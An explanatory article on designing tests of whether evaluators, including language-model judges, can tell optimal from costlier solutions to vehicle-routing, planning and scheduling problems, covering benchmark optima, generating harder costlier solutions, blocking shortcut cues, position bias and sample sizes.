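In the capacitated vehicle-routing problem, vehicles with limited space deliver goods from a depot to customers, and the cost is the total distance they drive. The problem is harder to solve to optimality than the TSP, and its standard libraries mix proven optima with "best-known" values. A best-known value is the cost of the best solution anybody has submitted, so C* is either equal to it or lower.

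The most widely used collection is the X set, with 100 instances of 100 to 1,000 customers. *The XL Instances for the Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem* (2026) reports that 61 of them have proven optimal solutions and that nobody had improved a best-known value in the set since June 2021. *Updates* (2026), from CVRPLib, the online library that hosts the set, records that a researcher at Tongji University submitted a shorter solution to one of the other 39, X-n766-k71, on 22 November 2026, with a length of 114,413. The organisers of a competition on CVRPLib had reasonably thought that most of those 39 best-known values were probably optimal.

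If a test had treated the previous solution as optimal, an evaluator who correctly called it suboptimal would have lost a mark. Something similar happened in 2023 with C1_6_3, an instance that also has delivery times. When two researchers proved its optimal cost, their optimal solution was better than the best one known until then.

CVRPLib accepts an improved solution from anyone once somebody has checked it, but it requires a citable reference for the method behind any claim of optimality.

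Best-known values are still useful, because any solution with a higher cost is certainly suboptimal. An experimenter can use these instances to compare two solutions or to ask for an improvement on one that is clearly too long, but not to label a solution optimal.

A safer source of proven optimal costs is CVRPLib's *XML100 Instances for the Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem*. All 10,000 instances have proven optimal solutions, and they vary in where the depot is, how the customers cluster, how much they order and how long the routes are. Every instance has exactly 100 customers, so an experimenter can't use them to test whether accuracy falls with size. CVRPLib also supplies the generator, which can make instances of other sizes, but the experimenter then has to prove their optimal costs.

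### Lower bounds for schedules

The makespan of a schedule is its finishing time. Suppose two jobs each have to go through machine 1 and then machine 2. Job P needs 3 hours on machine 1 and 2 hours on machine 2, and job Q needs 1 hour on machine 1 and 4 hours on machine 2.

| Order | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, then P | Q 0–1, P 1–4 | Q 1–5, P 5–7 | 7 |
| P, then Q | P 0–3, Q 3–4 | P 3–5, Q 5–9 | 9 |

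Machine 2 can't start before time 1, because no job leaves machine 1 sooner. It then has 2 + 4 = 6 hours of work, so no schedule can finish before 1 + 6 = 7. Starting with Q finishes at 7, so it is optimal. Starting with P gives a gap of 2/7, or about 29%.

*Benchmarks for basic scheduling problems* (Taillard, 1993) gives a simple lower bound of this general kind for each type of problem in a large set of random instances. It counts an instance as solved when a schedule meets the bound, but often no schedule does. Suppose one job needs 1 hour on each of two machines and another needs 4 hours on each. The longer job alone takes 8 hours, and no simple count of the work on either machine gives a higher bound, but both possible orders take 9 hours.

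Constraint solvers can close such gaps. The solver sets a target for the makespan and works out what it implies about when each task can start. To finish by time 8, the 4-hour job must run on machine 1 from time 0 to 4 and on machine 2 from 4 to 8. The 1-hour job then can't use machine 1 until time 4, so it isn't ready for machine 2 until time 5, when that machine is busy until time 8. No schedule can therefore meet the target, and 9 is optimal. When these deductions don't show whether the target can be met, the solver tries putting one task before another and then after it, much as branch and cut considers tours with and without a particular leg.

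In job-shop problems, where each job has its own route through the machines, this can take anything from under a minute to days. ScheduleOpt's *JSPLib* tracks the standard instances along with the best lower and upper bounds that anyone has established. Its entries show that the number of jobs is a poor guide to how hard the proof will be:

| Instance | Jobs × machines | Best bounds on the makespan | Status |
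|---|---|---|---|
| ft10 | 10 × 10 | 930 | Proven in under a minute |
| swv07 | 20 × 15 | 1,541 to 1,594 | Open |
| yn2 | 20 × 20 | 904 | Proven in 40 hours |
| ta30 | 20 × 20 | 1,562 to 1,584 | Open |
| ta51 | 50 × 15 | 2,760 | Proven in under a minute |

The instance with 50 jobs is easier than the ones with 20, probably because a machine with that many jobs is rarely idle, so a simple bound on its workload comes close to the optimum.

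As of May 2026, 100 of the 332 ordinary job-shop instances in the library were open, meaning that nobody had proved an optimal makespan. These were 12 of the 80 that Taillard published, 3 of the 20 in the swv set, 45 of the 80 in the dmu set and 40 of the 90 in the tai set. Of the 24 instances in which jobs can return to the same machine, one more was open. The upper and lower bounds for open instances are usually close. The best known schedule for ta30 finishes at 1,584, and no schedule can finish before 1,562, so its gap is at most 1.4%. The gap might also be zero, so an experimenter can't label the schedule optimal or suboptimal.

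Published values can also be wrong. Several sources give 665 as the makespan of a schedule for the instance abz8, and cite a doctoral thesis for it. ScheduleOpt checked the thesis and found that the schedule presented there has a makespan of 667. The 665 in the thesis is quoted from earlier literature, probably because of a typing error. A solver has since proved, in ten hours, that no schedule can finish before 667. Anyone who took 665 as the optimum would have marked every optimal schedule as suboptimal.

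### Choosing a range of sizes

Using only instances with a proven optimum can distort a test of whether accuracy falls as problems grow. If a solver proves the optimum for every instance with 10 jobs but only half of those with 30, and the experimenter discards the rest, the large instances that remain are the ones that were easy for the solver. They may also be easier for an evaluator, so accuracy could look steady across sizes when it would have fallen on the full set of instances.

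The simplest remedy is to stop at the largest size where the solver still proves the optimal cost of nearly every instance, and to report how many it failed on. This limit hardly matters for tours, since Concorde can handle far more cities than an evaluator can, but it may restrict tests of general planning and job-shop scheduling to quite small problems.

Experimenters can also make problems harder by changing properties other than size. Katz and colleagues suggest scaling by plan length, number of objects or other properties of the domain. Mantenoglou and colleagues add constraints, which can lengthen the optimal plan without changing the number of objects. In Blocksworld, an experimenter could vary the number of deadlocks while keeping the number of blocks fixed. This would separate the difficulty of reading a long problem from the difficulty of judging a plan for it.

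### Fresh instances

Standard instances are convenient because someone has already proven their optimal costs, but the answers may have been in a language model's training data. ScheduleOpt publishes the optimal makespans along with the instances and the best solutions. A model that had memorized 930 as the optimum for ft10 could judge any ft10 schedule by comparing its finishing time with 930, without considering whether a better schedule exists.

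Katz and colleagues therefore recommend generating fresh instances. They also warn that randomly splitting a data set can leave nearly identical problems on both sides. For instance, renaming the blocks in a problem changes the text but not the optimal plan, so it helps to check for renamed copies as well as exact duplicates.

Randomly generated instances can be shared by publishing the generating method and the seed, which is the starting value of the random number generator. These completely determine Taillard's instances, so a few numbers on a page were enough to distribute them in 1993. *Scaling LLM Planning* likewise generates its 2,296 workflow problems from a single published seed. An experimenter who wants to reuse a test could publish the generator immediately and withhold the seeds until later.

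### Several optimal solutions

Instances with a single optimal solution are rare in Blocksworld. In the 50-block problem above, a plan has to clear seven blocks from one tower and three from another, and it can alternate between the towers in 120 different ways, all with 22 actions. Some of the blocks could also go onto other towers instead of the table without adding actions.

The label must therefore depend on a solution's cost, not on whether it matches a stored answer. *Scaling LLM Planning* uses a planner called K* to produce a set of optimal plans, then compares only plan lengths. Planners that return many plans can also supply costlier ones. Because only cost matters, a pair of solutions with equal cost has no right answer, however different they look, and doesn't belong in a test of pairwise accuracy.

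### Rounding and the exact definition of cost

Most tour solvers use rounded distances, and rounding can change which tour is shortest. Suppose two tours differ in only two legs, which measure 2.4 and 2.4 in the first tour and 2.6 and 1.6 in the second. The second tour is shorter, since its two legs add up to 4.2 and the first tour's add up to 4.8. After each leg is rounded to the nearest whole number, the first tour's legs add up to 4 and the second's to 5, so the first tour appears shorter.

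In 1954, Dantzig and colleagues subtracted 11 from each road distance in miles, divided the result by 17 and rounded it to a whole number. The subtraction and division don't affect the ranking of tours, because every tour of the same cities has the same number of legs, but they noted that the rounding could make a tour optimal that was not optimal in miles. An evaluator who calculates exact distances from the cities' coordinates could therefore be right and still disagree with the label. Giving the evaluator the solver's table of distances avoids this problem.

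Libraries can differ in what they minimise as well as in how they round. For one family of delivery problems with time windows, CVRPLib minimises total distance, truncating each distance to one decimal place. The *400 customers* page from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, minimises the number of vehicles first and distance second, using far more precise distances. SINTEF warns that the two kinds of result are "not directly comparable". CVRPLib's newest set of such problems also appears to put vehicles first. In November 2026 it listed a solution for XTW-n895 with 21 routes and a length of 56,608 as an improvement, although an earlier one with 22 routes had a length of only 50,342. An evaluator who compared only distances would prefer the earlier solution.

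### Checking the labels independently

Before using any solution, the experimenter should run it through a checker that is separate from the program that produced it. For plans, the checker is usually VAL, which Bohnet and colleagues used for every plan in their study. VAL doesn't cover every planning language. Because it lacked some features the problems needed, *Scaling LLM Planning* tested validity with a planner instead. A short program is enough to check a tour or a schedule, and it can recalculate the cost at the same time.

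A validity checker can't confirm C*, so the experimenter needs a second method, such as a different solver or, for the smallest instances, a complete list of tours. ScheduleOpt follows a similar policy. It classes an instance as "closed" when the literature gives matching upper and lower bounds, and moves it to "hard" only after one of ScheduleOpt's own reference solvers has reproduced the proof.

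## Making valid solutions that cost more without giving the answer away

Once a solver has returned an optimal solution, the experimenter needs costlier valid solutions to compare with it. These are easy to make, because any change that keeps an optimal solution valid either raises its cost or leaves it the same. But each method of making them leaves a recognizable pattern. If every costlier plan contains a pointless step, or every costlier tour crosses itself, an evaluator can score well by looking for that pattern, and the experimenter learns little about how well the evaluator judges quality in general.

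### Plans with removable actions and plans without

Suppose blocks A, B, C and D all stand on the table and the goal is to have B on A. The optimal plan picks up B and stacks it on A. *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) gives a costlier plan that picks up C and stacks it on D before doing the same two actions. Removing both extra actions leaves the optimal plan, but removing only one breaks the plan. Without the pick-up there is nothing to stack on D, and without the stacking the hand still holds C when it should pick up B.

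Other plans are too long even though every action in them is needed. Suppose a truck and a parcel are at A, the parcel has to go to C, and roads join all three of A, B and C. One valid plan is to load the parcel, drive from A to B, drive from B to C, and unload. Unloading at C requires the parcel to be on the truck and the truck to be at C, which it reaches only by making both drives. So no subset of the actions can be removed, but the plan takes four actions when three are enough, because the truck could drive directly from A to C. Salerno and colleagues call a plan with no removable actions "perfectly justified", but such a plan need not be optimal.

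The order of a plan's actions can determine its type. Suppose A sits on B and C sits on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. This is a deadlock, because each upper block covers the place where the other has to go. The optimal plan sets one of them aside and takes six actions. The two plans below contain the same eight actions in different orders.

| Step | No removable actions | Two removable actions |
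|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack A from B | Unstack A from B |
| 2 | Put A down | Put A down |
| 3 | Unstack C from D | Unstack C from D |
| 4 | Put C down | Put C down |
| 5 | Pick up A | Pick up C |
| 6 | Stack A on D | Stack C on B |
| 7 | Pick up C | Pick up A |
| 8 | Stack C on B | Stack A on D |

In the right-hand plan, the hand puts C down and picks it up again, so an evaluator can shorten the plan by deleting steps 4 and 5. In the left-hand plan, the hand has to put C down before it can pick up A, and every other step is also needed, so an evaluator can shorten the plan only by both reordering and deleting steps. Improving the truck plan requires an action it doesn't contain, driving from A to C.

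A good test should include both types and report accuracy on each. Removable actions are realistic, since planners built for speed produce many of them. Salerno and colleagues found that half the actions in one planner's output for a data-network domain were redundant, as were 55% in another planner's output for a hiking domain. But an evaluator can find removable actions by studying the plan it has, while detecting the other type requires thinking of a different plan.

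### How to test for removable actions

The standard quick test is action elimination. Nakhost and Müller (2010), in *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search*, present it as a way to improve plans, and Salerno and colleagues trace the same procedure back to 1992. It works as follows:

1. Tentatively delete the first action.
2. Simulate the rest of the plan in order, and delete every later action whose preconditions no longer hold.
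3. If the goal holds at the end, make all these deletions permanent. If it doesn't, restore the actions.
4. Go on to the next remaining action and repeat until the end of the plan.

In the first example, deleting the pick-up of C leaves the hand with nothing to stack on D, so the procedure deletes the stacking too. The last two actions still reach the goal, so the procedure keeps both deletions. In the truck example, the parcel doesn't reach C after any of the four trial deletions, so the procedure leaves the plan unchanged.

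For a plan of n actions with at most p preconditions each, one trial takes time proportional to n × p, and the whole test takes time proportional to n² × p. A plan of 20 actions with three preconditions each needs at most about 1,200 precondition checks.

The price of this speed is that action elimination can miss removable actions. It deletes a later action only if that action has become impossible, and sometimes a later action is still possible but now does harm. It can also settle for the wrong deletions. Salerno and colleagues give an abstract example that is easier to follow with lamps. Three lamps are off and all must be on. The plan has five actions:

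1. Turn lamps 1 and 2 on together.
2. Turn lamps 1 and 2 off together.
3. Turn lamp 1 on.
4. Turn lamp 3 on.
5. Turn lamp 2 on.

Action elimination deletes action 1 and also action 2, which is impossible without it. The remaining three actions are then all needed, but keeping only actions 1 and 4 would have reached the goal.

Deciding for certain whether any set of actions is removable is NP-complete, but plans of the length an evaluator would read are short enough for a program to try every subset. A plan of 20 actions has about a million. For longer plans, Salerno and colleagues turn the question into a new planning problem, in which an optimal planner determines which of the original actions to keep.

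### ACPBench's justification task

The closest existing test of whether language models notice removable actions is the justification task in *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of seven planning skills across 13 domains. The model sees a plan and answers either a yes/no question about removing a particular action or pair of actions, or a question with four options. To build the task, Kokel and colleagues generated up to a thousand plans per problem and looked for single actions and pairs of consecutive actions that could or could not be removed. Where possible, they also cut each plan off at most two actions after it reaches the goal, so that a long useless ending doesn't give the answer away.

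*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) made the task open-ended. The model has to remove one action or one pair of consecutive actions and write out the shortened plan. If nothing in the original plan can be removed, the benchmark's program adds something that can. In the published example, a ferry has to take two cars across the water one at a time, which needs seven actions, but the plan shown has 13. The ferry makes two unnecessary return trips, and at the end a car that has already arrived boards again and gets off.

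| Model | Yes/no (chance 50%) | Four options (chance 25%) | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 70% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 90% | 87% | 59% |
| o1-mini | 80% | 84% | 44% |
| o1-preview | 88% | 89% | 46% |

The open-ended scores probably understate what the models could do. A program accepted an answer only if it was a valid plan made by deleting actions from the original. In several cases Llama 3.1 405B gave a valid, shorter plan that was not a subset of the original, and these answers were marked wrong. In a test of quality, they would deserve full marks. The experiment also capped answers at 1,000 tokens for most models, which may have lowered the scores of those that reason at length.

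These models are old, and newer ones do the task easily. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the open-ended questions to openly available models with up to 27 billion parameters. They estimated statistically that justification was the easiest of the benchmark's eight tasks, and they call it "near-trivial".

In every format, the task measures something narrower than judging optimality. A model can answer the yes/no question by deleting the named action and checking whether the plan is still valid, without considering whether a different route would have a lower cost. A model that scored 100% could therefore still accept the truck's detour through B.

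Models can also learn to recognise removable actions from examples. Kokel and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ACPBench questions from eight domains and tested it on five others. Its accuracy on yes/no justification questions rose from 42% to 98%. If all the costlier plans in a test had removable actions, a model with similar training could score very well without having learned to judge routes.

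### Getting costlier plans from a planner

A top-k planner continues after finding the first optimal plan and returns the k lowest-cost plans in order of cost. If every action costs 1, their costs can be C*, C* + 1 and so on, often with many plans at each cost. In Blocksworld, the next cost after C* is C* + 2 if the hand has to finish empty. Otherwise it can be C* + 1, because the hand can lift another block after reaching the goal. Mantenoglou and colleagues and *Scaling LLM Planning* used SymK and K* to find optimal plans, and both planners can produce such lists.

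Lists of the cheapest plans can include plans with removable actions, so an experimenter who doesn't want these has to test each plan. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners*, used SymK to find the five cheapest plans for each of their problems. In one problem, C sits on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. The optimal plan picks up B and stacks it on C. Another plan on the list lifts C off A and puts it back before doing the same two actions. Salerno and colleagues warn that many alternative plans in such lists are useful plans with loops added.

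A short list may also contain no costlier plans. The 50-block problem above has at least 120 optimal plans, so a request for the 100 lowest-cost plans could return only optimal ones. Asking for all plans up to a chosen cost is safer, if the planner allows it and there are not too many.

A more direct way to get plans in which every action is needed is to forbid one action from the optimal plan, solve the restricted problem with an optimal planner, and then lift the ban. Forbidding the drive from A to C, for instance, produces the detour through B. If every action has a positive cost, the new plan can't contain removable actions, because deleting them would give a cheaper plan that also avoids the forbidden action, and the new plan is already the cheapest of those. The experimenter only has to check that the new plan costs more than C*, since another optimal plan may not use the forbidden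 action. Forbidding different actions gives different gaps, so this method also helps when gap size is a variable in the experiment.

Mantenoglou and colleagues' constraints work in a similar way, but only some of them guarantee that every action in the plan is needed. Requiring the plan to avoid a locked door gives this guarantee, just as forbidding a road does. If the plan must instead deliver a box on the way, it contains actions that can be removed once the delivery is no longer required.

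Plans without removable actions still differ in how easy they are to improve. Nakhost and Müller's second method can measure this. It explores up to L states around each state that the plan passes through, joins everything it finds into one network, and looks for the lowest-cost route through it. Doubling L until a lower-cost plan appears shows roughly how far an evaluator would have to look beyond the given plan. Many planners produce plans that can be improved by searching close by. On the problems of a 2008 planning competition, combining this search with action elimination would have moved any of the planners in third to fifth place up to second.

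### Tours that are too long

The simplest way to build a tour is the nearest-neighbour method, which always goes to the closest unvisited city and returns home at the end. Suppose four cities lie along a straight road at kilometres 0, 2, 3 and 7. Starting at 2, the method goes to 3, then 0, then 7, and back to 2, for a total of 1 + 3 + 7 + 5 = 16 km. The optimal tour covers the road once in each direction, which takes 14 km. Like this one, nearest-neighbour tours often have short legs at first and long ones near the end to reach the cities left behind.

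Insertion methods start with a small loop and add one city at a time. Putting city k between neighbours i and j adds

d(i, k) + d(k, j) − d(i, j)

where d is the distance between two cities. The method inserts each city where it adds least. Versions differ in which city they take next, for example the nearest to the loop or the farthest from it. In the four-city rectangle above, the loop W–X–Y–W has length 12. Adding Z between Y and W costs 4 + 3 − 5 = 2, which gives the optimal tour of 14. The other two places cost 4 and 6 and give the tours of 16 and 18. An experimenter can therefore make a costlier tour by deliberately inserting a city in the second-best place.

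The 2-opt exchange changes a complete tour. It removes two legs, a–b and c–d, and adds a–c and b–d, so that the tour visits the cities from b to c in the opposite order. The length changes by

d(a, c) + d(b, d) − d(a, b) − d(c, d)

A negative result means a shorter tour. In W–Y–X–Z–W, replacing the diagonals W–Y and X–Z with W–X and Y–Z changes the length by 4 + 4 − 5 − 5 = −2, from 16 to 14. Reversing the exchange turns the optimal tour into one of length 16, and the formula gives the new length without adding up the whole tour.

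Random exchanges often make the tour cross itself, which an optimal tour never does when distances are straight lines on a flat map. Suppose legs a–b and c–d cross at a point P. Going straight from a to c is shorter than going through P, and so is going straight from b to d. The two routes through P have the same total length as the crossing legs, so replacing those legs with a–c and b–d always shortens the tour. An evaluator who sees a drawing can therefore tell from a single crossing that the tour is not optimal, without measuring anything, and people do seem to rely on crossings.

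To make a harder test, a program starts with a random tour and applies 2-opt exchanges that shorten it until none are left. The resulting local optimum has no crossings, because any crossing would allow another improvement, but it can still be longer than the optimal tour.

For example, four cities might lie at the corners of a rectangle 24 wide and 14 high, with a fifth city, M, 5 above the middle of the bottom side. M is then 13 from each bottom corner and 15 from each top corner. An optimal tour has no crossings, so it must visit the corners in order around the edge, with M between two of them. The perimeter is 76. Visiting M between the bottom corners adds 13 + 13 − 24 = 2, for a total of 78. Visiting it between the top corners adds 15 + 15 − 24 = 6, for a total of 82. Visiting it between the two corners of either short side gives 90. The optimum is therefore 78, and the tour of length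 82 has a gap of about 5%.

The tour of length 82 allows only five 2-opt exchanges, and all of them lengthen it (by about 1.8, 1.8, 8, 8 and 27.6), so 2-opt stops there. Shortening it to 78 means moving M from the top side to the bottom, which replaces three legs at once. Neither tour crosses itself or can be improved by a single 2-opt exchange, so an evaluator who compares them without adding up the legs has to judge the route as a whole. Running 2-opt from many random starting tours usually produces plenty of such local optima, and the experimenter keeps those longer than C*.

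### Schedules that finish late

To make a costlier schedule, the experimenter swaps two neighbouring tasks on one machine and recalculates all the start times. In the two-job example above, putting P before Q instead of after it raises the finishing time from 7 to 9.

In a job shop, swapping the order of two jobs on a machine can make a schedule impossible. Suppose job 1 needs machine 1 and then machine 2, while job 2 needs machine 2 and then machine 1. If machine 1 must process job 2 first and machine 2 must process job 1 first, each machine waits for the other and neither can start.

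Swapping tasks on the critical path avoids this. The critical path is a chain of tasks that runs from the start of the schedule to its finish, with each task starting as soon as the one before it ends. Suppose two tasks are consecutive both on this path and on one machine. Swapping them could cause circular waiting only if another chain of tasks also led from the first to the second. That chain would take time, so the second task could not start the moment the first ended, as it does on the critical path. The swap is therefore always valid. A swap elsewhere may also be valid, but it often leaves the finishing time unchanged, which makes the new schedule optimal too and so unsuitable for the test.

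After the swap, every task should start as early as the new order allows. Otherwise the costlier schedule may contain obvious idle time. Tasks in the optimal schedule should also start as early as its order allows, because solvers sometimes leave gaps that don't affect the cost.

### Shortcuts to block

The most obvious shortcut is to count lines. If every action costs 1, the plan with fewer lines is always cheaper. If actions have different costs, the shorter plan can cost more. Suppose loading and unloading cost 1 each, the drive from A to B costs 3, the drive from B to C costs 4, and the direct drive from A to C costs 10 because of a toll. The four-action plan now costs 9 and the three-action plan costs 12. If the cheaper plan is the longer one in half the pairs where the lengths differ, counting lines does no better than guessing, but the evaluator can still find the cheaper plan by adding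 up the costs.

When an evaluator sees only one plan and must judge whether it is optimal, counting the actions or adding up their costs isn't enough, provided that length doesn't predict the answer. If most optimal plans in the test have six actions and most suboptimal ones have eight, an evaluator can learn to reject the long ones. The experimenter can prevent this by matching lengths, for example by pairing the eight-action plan for Sussman's anomaly with an optimal eight-action plan for a different problem.

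| Cue | Where it comes from | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| More lines | Equal action costs | Unequal costs, or single plans matched for length |
| An action followed by its reverse | Inserted steps, top-k lists | Include plans without removable actions |
| Crossing legs | Random exchanges, nearest neighbour | Use 2-opt local optima |
| Long legs at the end of the list | Nearest neighbour | Choose the starting city and direction at random for both tours |
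| Needless idle time | Swaps without new start times | Start every task as early as possible in both schedules |
| Wording, numbering or layout | Solutions from different programs | Print every solution from one template |
| Tidy or alphabetical order of steps | A planner's way of breaking ties | Shuffle steps whose order doesn't matter, in both plans |
| Position in the pair | Always showing the optimal solution first | Choose the order at random |

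Style matters most when the two solutions come from different sources. If a planner produces the optimal plans and a language model produces the costlier ones, the evaluator may simply prefer the neater text or the more familiar format. Shuffling steps can also change whether a plan has removable actions. The two eight-action plans above differ only in which of two blocks reaches its final place first, but only one has removable actions. The experimenter should therefore repeat the tests for validity and removable actions after any shuffle.

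### Baselines that use only the cues

No list of shortcuts is complete, so it helps to measure how often the known ones identify the better solution. A cue-only baseline is a simple program that uses only one feature. One might pick the plan with fewer lines, another the tour without crossings, and a third the schedule with less idle time. Each runs on the same pairs as the evaluator and guesses when the two solutions don't differ on its feature.

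Suppose a test has 200 pairs of tours, each containing an optimal tour and a longer one. The longer tour crosses itself in 120 pairs. A program that looks only for crossings gets those 120 right and about half of the other 80, for a score of about 80%. An evaluator that also scores 80% may have noticed only crossings, so its accuracy on the 80 pairs without them is much more informative. If it gets about 40 of those right, it is guessing on them. Using crossings is legitimate, because a crossing proves that a tour is too long, but the overall score would give a false idea of how well the evaluator judges tours without them.

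Several weak cues can add up to a strong one. To check for this, the experimenter can train a simple classifier on all the listed features together, using some of the instances, and test it on the rest. For pairs meant to be free of shortcuts, its accuracy should be close to 50%. If it is well above that, the experimenter needs to fix the generator before giving the test to any evaluator.

The experimenter can also check for giveaways without a list of features, by showing the evaluator the same pairs with meaningless city labels and without the information needed to work out the costs, such as the distance table or the action costs. An evaluator who still picks the lower-cost solution much more than half the time is responding to something in how the solutions are written.

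## Running the test and measuring accuracy as problems grow

Once the solutions are ready, the experimenter must choose which pairs to show, decide what help the evaluator may have, and collect enough verdicts to tell a real change in accuracy from chance. Accuracy can rise or fall with problem size even when the evaluator is equally careful at every size, so the experimenter must also interpret the results cautiously.

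### A grid of sizes and gaps

The experimenter should fix the sizes and gaps before collecting any verdicts. For tours, the sizes might be 10, 25, 50 and 100 cities and the gaps 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, which makes a grid of 16 cells. Each pair contains an optimal tour and a longer one whose gap is close to the cell's value, say between 1.8% and 2.2% in the 2% cells. Every cell gets the same number of pairs.

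Plans allow less choice of gap size than tours do. Blocksworld costs usually rise in steps of two actions, so a gap of 5% requires an optimal plan of at least 40 actions.

### Both orders, ties and missing answers

The evaluator should see each pair twice, once with the better solution first and once with it second. Always picking the first solution then scores exactly 50%.

AI models often let the order of the options decide their verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four language models compare summaries of news articles that were matched for length. When the models had to pick one, they contradicted themselves by choosing the same position in both orders on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the layout. They usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article. In a test of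 tours, the table of distances takes the article's place, so the table should stay in the same position throughout. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that three smaller models gave inconsistent verdicts in 25% to 76% of cases.

The order in which two answers are shown probably matters most when they are close in quality. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, analysed more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 models and found that consistency depended strongly on the difference in quality between the two answers and only weakly on their length. Part of this link comes from their method, since they estimated quality from the models' own verdicts and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. A test with known costs avoids that problem.

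A pair scores 1 if the evaluator is right in both orders, 0 if it is wrong in both, and ½ if its choice changes with the order. Pairwise accuracy is the average score. Reporting the share of pairs with each score also helps. Suppose one evaluator recognises the shorter tour in 60% of pairs and picks whichever tour is shown first in the rest. Another is right in both orders on 80% of pairs and wrong in both on 20%. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but the second evaluator's mistakes are consistent, so the experimenter can look for a cause, such as a preference for tours with a neat outline.

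Pairwise accuracy should exclude pairs with equal costs, but a separate set of them can test for position bias. If the evaluator has to choose, any preference for one position on these pairs is bias. The experimenter can also run a version of the whole test that allows the answer "equal" and gives it half a mark when the costs differ.

Allowing "equal" does not reliably make verdicts more consistent. In Zarei and colleagues' study, it increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings when the models gave one overall preference. Having the models both judge one criterion at a time and write an analysis first cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. But much of the agreement then came from answering "equal" twice, and the models picked the same winner both times in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. Zarei and colleagues could not tell whether "equal" was right because they had no true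 ranking of the summaries, but an experimenter who knows the costs can.

Some answers will contain no verdict, because the evaluator ran out of time or space or refused to choose. These should have their own column. If an evaluator judges 400 pairs, gives no verdict on 40 and is right on 270, its accuracy is 75% on the pairs it answered and 67.5% on all of them. If missing verdicts become more common as problems grow, accuracy on answered pairs can stay steady while accuracy on all pairs falls.

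The same applies when the evaluator has to supply a cheaper solution, because an invalid proposal and a valid one that costs no less are different failures. Bohnet and colleagues measured validity and cost separately when testing how well Gemini 3 Pro produces plans. Putting two target blocks in each tower instead of one left the share of valid plans at about 58% but reduced the share of optimal plans from 21% to 10%, a drop that a success rate would have hidden.

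### What the evaluator may use

The results should state whether the evaluator had to answer at once, could reason at length, could run code or could call a solver, because a score such as 80% means little without this information.

Reasoning alone clearly improves a model's judgments. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol judged how well AI agents carried out computer tasks. As its reasoning setting went from none to the maximum, its average score for judging single steps rose from 74.8 to 82.0, and its score for whole tasks rose from 86.5 to 93.0.

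Code makes a larger difference when the work is mostly arithmetic. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy dropped as the numbers got longer for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version's remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying its answer. An evaluator that can run code should therefore compare two tours almost perfectly at any size, and its accuracy on pairs will mainly reflect whether it used the tool. Judging a single tour with code is a more interesting test, because the evaluator has to choose what to search for. If it can call a solver such as Concorde, the test measures whether it does so at the right times.

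The information an evaluator has can matter as much as its tools. When Gemini 3 Pro judged agents' plans in *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), it agreed with human labels 92% of the time when it had a reference answer and 81% when it didn't. Those labels measured correctness rather than cost, but revealing C* to an evaluator would have a similar effect. Katz and colleagues recommend reporting the full budget, including time, memory, tool calls and retries. For people, the equivalents are the time limit and whether they had paper, a ruler or a calculator.

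### Accuracy, ranking and extra cost

Pairwise accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose half the pairs in a test have a gap of 2% and half have a gap of 20%. Two evaluators each get 10 of 100 pairs wrong, one only on small gaps and the other only on large ones. Both have an accuracy of 90%, but the first evaluator's choices cost on average 0.2% more than the optimum, and the second's cost 2% more. Guessing would give an average of 5.5% more. The average extra cost is the better measure for anyone who would use the evaluator's choices.

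Planning competitions use a related score, which Katz and colleagues describe as C*/C, where C* is the lowest known cost and C is the cost of the plan being scored. The eight-action plan for Sussman's anomaly would score 6/8, or 0.75. Averaging this score over the solutions an evaluator chose is another way to measure how much its mistakes increase cost.

When the evaluator scores solutions one at a time, the natural measure is Spearman's rank correlation. The experimenter ranks m solutions by their true gap and again by the evaluator's score, takes the difference d between the two ranks of each solution, and calculates

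ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (m(m² − 1))

A ρ of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order, while random scores give a ρ of 0 on average. If an evaluator ranks five solutions correctly but swaps the second and third, the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. As with any test based on scores, the solutions should come from different instances.

### How many pairs each cell needs

An accuracy p measured on N independent pairs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), and the true accuracy usually lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one. This range is called the 95% interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error alongside every score, and the interval can be calculated from it. For an interval of ±5 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%,

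N = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.2

so each cell needs about 385 pairs. Near 90%, 139 would be enough. The full grid of 16 cells takes 6,160 pairs, or 12,320 verdicts in both orders, for each tool condition. This is affordable with an AI model but far too much for one person, so tests of people need a smaller grid or many participants.

A pair shown in both orders still counts as one pair. The half marks reduce the variation somewhat, so the formula gives an interval that is slightly too wide. Taking many pairs from one instance causes a more serious error by making the interval too narrow, because an evaluator who finds one pair hard will probably find the others hard too. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. An error that large would leave 385 pairs with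 the precision of about 43 independent pairs. The simplest solution is to use one pair per instance in each cell. The same instance can still appear at several gaps, and comparing its results across gaps gives a more precise estimate of the effect of gap.

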